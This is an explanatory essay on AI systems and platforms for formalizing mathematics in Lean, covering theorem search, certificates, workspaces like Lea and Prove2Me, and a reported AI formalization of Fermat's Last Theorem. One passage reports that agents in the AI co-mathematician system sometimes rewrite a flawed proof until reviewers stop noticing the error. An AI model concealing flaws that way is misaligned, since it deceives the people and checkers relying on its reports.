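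A blueprint covers one project and doesn't show which pieces of argument recur elsewhere. *The Tactician's Web of Large-Scale Formal Knowledge* (Blaauwbroek, 2024) describes a larger graph for another proof assistant, Coq. The graph connects definitions, theorems, tactics and the goals that remain at each point of a proof.

Jiang and colleagues want maps with three layers: informal concepts, Lean declarations (named definitions and theorems), and fragments of proofs. One concept might be Erdős's observation that if arrangements have fewer than one bad set on average, some arrangement has none. The map would link this concept to a Lean theorem about averages and to the lines in several proofs that apply the theorem. A prover with a new coloring problem could then go from the idea to working code.

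The paper presents the benefit of such a map as a hypothesis and proposes a test. Researchers would build the map from a fixed version of a library, leaving out whole families of related problems. They would then run one prover with the map, with keyword search, and with neither, on the same budget. The problems would come first from the families left out and then from a later version of the library. The map would count as helpful if its lemmas end up in more finished proofs and experts don't have to spend too long repairing it after each update. The paper reports no results from this test.

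### Searching for theorems

Some search tools for Lean, such as Loogle, look for statements with a given form. Others, such as LeanSearch, convert each statement into a list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get similar lists. A user can then find a theorem by describing it, without knowing its name. Jiang and colleagues cite a search engine by Luke Alexander and others that also searches by meaning and covers nine million theorems.

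Search can matter a lot on a single problem. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system answered a question in representation theory after finding the exact statements of theorems in the relevant papers. Models without access to those papers applied more general theorems and couldn't match the conditions correctly.

But the agents in *Eureka*, the public proving service, rarely used theorem search. On the 1,896 entries they solved, they averaged 0.3 search calls per entry, compared with 13.7 calls to Lean to test possible steps. They may have known most of the library from training, and some of their many general computer commands may also have been searches. A large search engine probably helps more with recent or obscure results than with the standard library.

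### Finding the pattern behind two proofs

Search finds a theorem that somebody has already stated. A method called anti-unification looks for a general statement behind two particular ones. It compares two expressions part by part, keeps what they share, and puts a variable wherever they differ. For example, these two facts show that the sum of two multiples of 2 is a multiple of 2, and that the same is true for 3:

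2·a + 2·b = 2·(a + b)

3·a + 3·b = 3·(a + b)

They differ in three places, and each time the first has 2 where the second has 3. The method uses the same variable for the same difference, so it gives

X·a + X·b = X·(a + b)

This is the general rule for multiples. If each place had its own variable, the pattern would be X·a + Y·b = Z·(a + b), which also covers both facts but is usually false.

Even the best pattern is only a guess, so a prover still has to check it. For example, 2·2 = 2 + 2 and 0·0 = 0 + 0 are both true, but their common pattern, X·X = X + X, is false for every other number.

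The method also depends on notation. If the second fact is written a·3 + b·3 = (a + b)·3, every factor differs from its counterpart, and the pattern is just U·V + W·X = Y·Z. Data structures called e-graphs store many equal forms of an expression together, so they might help by letting a program compare 2·a with both a·3 and 3·a. They would not help with arguments written in terms as different as Gauss's and Galois's.

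Applying anti-unification to two proofs could suggest a lemma for both. Jiang and colleagues list it as a candidate method but don't report that it has helped a prover. They propose testing new definitions on fresh tasks, which would work for such lemmas too.

### Answers that come with evidence

A prover can also pass part of a problem to other software, and whether anyone can check the answer depends on what the software returns. A satisfiability solver looks for a way to meet several conditions at once, such as these:

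1. p or q
2. not p, or q
3. p, or not q
4. not p, or not q

For the first three conditions, the solver can answer that p and q are both true, and anyone can confirm this by reading the conditions. All four together have no solution, so the solver can return its reasoning instead. Conditions 1 and 2 imply q, because q must hold whether or not p does. Conditions 3 and 4 similarly imply "not q", which is a contradiction. A proof assistant can check each step of this record, called a certificate, without trusting the solver, however long the record is.

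Computer algebra systems usually return only a formula. Some formulas are easy to check. For instance, one can confirm a factorization by multiplying the factors. Others hold only under conditions that aren't part of the formula. Suppose somebody wants the area under the curve 1/x² between −1 and 1. The system correctly finds that 1/x² is the derivative of −1/x. Subtracting the values of −1/x at the two ends gives −1 − 1 = −2, but the area can't be negative because the curve is never below zero. The subtraction rule applies only if the function has no break between the two ends, and 1/x² goes to infinity at 0.

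Jiang and colleagues want a record of the input, assumptions, output and any certificate for every call to an outside tool. They would measure how often a proof assistant can turn the tool's answer into its own proof, whether the workflow detects wrong answers, and whether results survive a change of assumptions. This already works well for some tools. For example, users of the proof assistant Isabelle have long handed steps to outside provers. Computer algebra systems need more work because their developers would have to add the certificates.

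### Keeping a record of failures

In an ordinary chat, a model loses what it learned from a failed attempt when the session ends. *LeanAgent* (2024) added each new proof to a database that it could use for later theorems. More recent systems also keep failures. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) can pass on a record of earlier attempts each time it tries again. The system in *Symbolic Search Is Not Exhausted* (2026) stores an atlas of its search, with failures sorted by type. It returns a result only when Lean has a complete proof of the original target, so an error in the atlas can waste time but can't make the system accept a false proof.

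Mistaken notes are still a problem. If one clumsy attempt at induction fails and an agent records that "induction doesn't work", later agents may avoid the right method. A useful record includes the attempted argument and the step where it failed.

*Eureka*'s gains from restarting may come partly from extra time, so a fair test would give two copies of an agent the same total compute and let only one use its notes.

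### Workspaces for a mathematician

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which Zheng and colleagues describe, combines several of these ideas. A mathematician discusses a problem with a coordinating agent and approves a list of goals. Other agents then search the literature, write code and try proofs in parallel. Reviewing agents must accept a report before the system marks it as finished, and the system keeps a record of failed attempts. The mathematician can step in at any time, and the coordinator asks for help when the work is stuck.

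The topologist Marc Lackenby used it on a question from the Kourovka Notebook, a well-known list of open problems in group theory. One can describe a group by naming some elements and the relations they satisfy. The question was whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one relation makes the group infinite. A simple example is the description with one named element, a, and the relation a² = 1. Without the relation, a, a², a³ and so on are all different, so the group is infinite.

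The system produced a proof that the answer is yes, but one of its own reviewing agents found a gap. Lackenby read the proof and the review, thought the strategy was very clever, and realized that he could fill the gap. If the system had discarded the flawed proof, he would not have seen it. He concluded that the system "works best when the user is familiar with the area."

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that other users found the system less effective. Sometimes an agent that can't repair an argument rewrites it until the reviewers no longer notice the error. Agents and reviewers also sometimes disagree endlessly, and the reasoning gets worse with each round. The proofs are all in ordinary language, so Lean doesn't catch these failures.

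*Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace of the same name for writing Lean. It keeps the blueprint, history and notes between sessions, and the mathematician can edit the proof while the agents work. In the developers' case study, a mathematician used it to prove an identity about partitions, the ways to write a number as a sum. The identity groups partitions by the largest square that fits inside their diagram, which has one row of dots for each part. Of the five partitions of 4, only 2 + 2 contains a two-by-two square. Lean's library had no such diagrams, so Lea had to build what it needed.

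The mathematician sent 28 messages, mostly to approve definitions or approaches. Only one step needed real correction, because an agent had proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of its target. Tsoukalas and colleagues saw the same problem in their outlines.

A companion tool connects Lea to papers that mathematicians are writing in Overleaf, an online editor. It marks each theorem as "formalized", "verified" or "disproved" according to Lean's checks. Only a person can add the label "audited", which means the Lean statement expresses what the author intended. The label disappears if anyone changes the theorem or something it depends on.

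Theo, another system in Jiang and colleagues' survey, translates research papers and tests new definitions by proving simple lemmas about them. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a method of this kind, in which several agents write competing Lean versions of a definition and try to prove the lemmas it should satisfy. The pipeline ranks the versions by the number of lemmas proved, a judging agent's rating of their faithfulness, and their length, with shorter versions preferred. Lemma tests would catch the problem with Lean's default subtraction, where 2 − 3 = 0. Subtraction should satisfy (a − b) + b = a, but here (2 − 3) + 3 is 3.

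*PaperFormalizer* (2026) lets each author keep a personal collection of Lean code that grows from paper to paper, so they can reuse their own work. In *MathCoPilot* (2026), a mathematician edits the plan of a proof and assigns individual claims to a proving agent.

### Shared platforms

*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a platform in August that lets strangers and their AI agents work on the same formalization. The platform stores statements separately from proofs, and nobody can change a statement after it is published. A proof may use statements that nobody has proved yet. The platform records such a proof as a sketch and counts the theorem as proved once all the statements used in the sketch have proofs.

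One of its projects formalized Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Huang proved that any set of more than half the corners of an n-dimensional cube contains a corner with at least √n neighbors in the set. In four dimensions, for example, any 9 of the 16 corners include one with at least two neighbors among the nine. The sketch reduced this theorem to three main lemmas about tables of numbers and a small connecting lemma. Agents could prove each lemma without loading the rest. When one agent proposed a false lemma, another disproved it, and the first added the missing condition.

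Anyone can submit a statement, so before work starts, people check the main theorem, its definitions and the most important lemmas. To help people who don't read Lean, an agent that hasn't seen the source translates the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the source. This might have prevented the mistake over Erdős Problem 124, because the translation should have shown that 1 counts as a power.

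TheoremDB is for open problems. Its makers say in Product Hunt's *TheoremDB.org* that it keeps failed approaches as well as proofs, so the next researcher can continue where the last one stopped. Other sites archive finished work. Lean Pool keeps completed projects by people or AI, most of them independent of one another, and the Palomar Registry only lists projects. Tau Ceti is building an AI-written library of basic theory on top of mathlib.

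Platforms like TheoremDB and Prove2Me become more useful as people reuse their contents. Prove2Me encourages reuse by giving contributors credit when another proof uses their statement. The share of its statements that other projects reuse would therefore be a good test of whether Prove2Me works as a library.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project, with five years of funding, to formalize a proof in Lean. *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean* (Brasca, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2025) formalizes a special case understood since the nineteenth century.

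In September 2026 Anthropic released a complete formal proof that Claude wrote in 11 days. It has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Claude generated about six billion tokens (pieces of text), roughly 460 per line of the final proof, so most of the output was probably reasoning and failed attempts.

People had already done most of the mathematics. Claude followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's proof, and built on mathlib. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also helped create Prove2Me, chose the project and occasionally set priorities, for example by asking for one important theorem "to be done soon". Dozens of Claude agents wrote the definitions, chose the intermediate statements and proved them.

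The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved the work to Prove2Me, which gave them a shared graph of statements, faster checking and a way to search for existing results. Work from the failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, not counting routine lines.

The final theorem is unusually easy to trust because its statement is short and a separate program confirmed that it matches the one in mathlib. But Lean can accept the proof even if some intermediate definitions of standard objects don't have their usual meaning. Although the proof would still be valid, anyone who reused those definitions elsewhere might prove something they didn't intend. People would have to audit the intermediate definitions before treating them as a library.

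The reliability of check marks also depends on the software. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a tiny, bogus proof of the theorem appear as checked. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and the developers have since fixed it.

The formalization proved no new theorem, but it confirmed Wiles's result and added formal versions of much algebra, geometry, harmonic analysis and number theory. Buzzard called the achievement extraordinary and said such AI-written code is now "robust enough to be built upon". He expects the techniques to help find errors in published mathematics and reduce the work of referees. His own project continues, partly because he had also promised to contribute code to the Lean project. Anthropic also published a written walk-through, and doesn't think a formal proof should replace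 an explanation that people can understand.

### Comparisons with and without these systems

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of mathematicians working with and without any of these systems. Patel and colleagues say they have none for Lea, and Chen and colleagues describe their projects as case studies. The comparisons that exist mostly measure AI agents, and other things changed at the same time:

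| Comparison | Result | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| AI co-mathematician against its base model, on the hardest FrontierMath problems | 48% against 19% | Computing budget and tools |
| Fermat agents before and after the move to Prove2Me | Failure, then a complete proof | Later agents could reuse earlier work |
| Textbook formalization on Prove2Me against a swarm run by one organization | 151,000 lines for about $400, against 130,000 for about $100,000 | Books, models and ways of counting cost |

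Epoch AI ran the FrontierMath test in May without showing the problems to the system's developers. It is the cleanest of the three, but it provides little evidence about collaboration because nobody steered the system.

In a survey that Patel and colleagues cite, 82% of students and researchers preferred to keep full or partial control over formalization, and 67% wanted to decide the strategy and delegate the mechanical work. These preferences don't show that control gives better results.

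Jiang and colleagues say that a proper study should fix the task, the interface, the budget and the person's role. A study could give each mathematician several problems of similar difficulty and randomly assign each one to a workspace or an ordinary chat with the same model. Counting proofs would not be enough, because a system that proves more but makes its mistakes harder to find may not save any work.

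### Whether better models will make this unnecessary

Some of this infrastructure may only make up for weaknesses that future models won't have. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) combined a general coding agent with Lean tools and, with no special training, solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam contest. The general model behind *Eureka* did almost as well on a much larger set. Tsoukalas and colleagues' simpler agent solved the same nine Erdős problems as their elaborate one. These results suggest that elaborate instructions and rating schemes can quickly become unnecessary.

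However, all of these systems could check proofs in Lean, so none was a model working alone. *LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that a framework of agents enabled general models to achieve the best results in formal proving. Even strong general models therefore benefit from some tools.

Long projects give a stronger reason to keep the infrastructure. A contest problem fits in one session, while the Fermat proof took six billion tokens. A model that could hold a million tokens at once would have to fill its memory 6,000 times, so it would need to keep notes elsewhere. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, concludes that agents' environments matter as much as the models. The Fermat project supports the weaker claim that a strong model failed without a shared record and succeeded with one, though a stronger model might have created its own record.

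Other parts of the infrastructure are needed however capable the model is. A model can't learn by reasoning alone what another team proved yesterday, or whether a person has confirmed that a definition means what its author intended. Somebody has to record these facts where others can find them. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians value being able to work with people they have never met. Shared records of statements and audits will probably outlast today's arrangements of planning and reviewing agents.

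Chen and colleagues point out that their projects can't separate the effect of a better model from that of a better platform. To do that, researchers would need to keep the model fixed and change only the platform, then repeat the experiment with each new model. If the platform's advantage shrinks each time, those who expect general models to be enough are right, at least for the tasks in the experiment.
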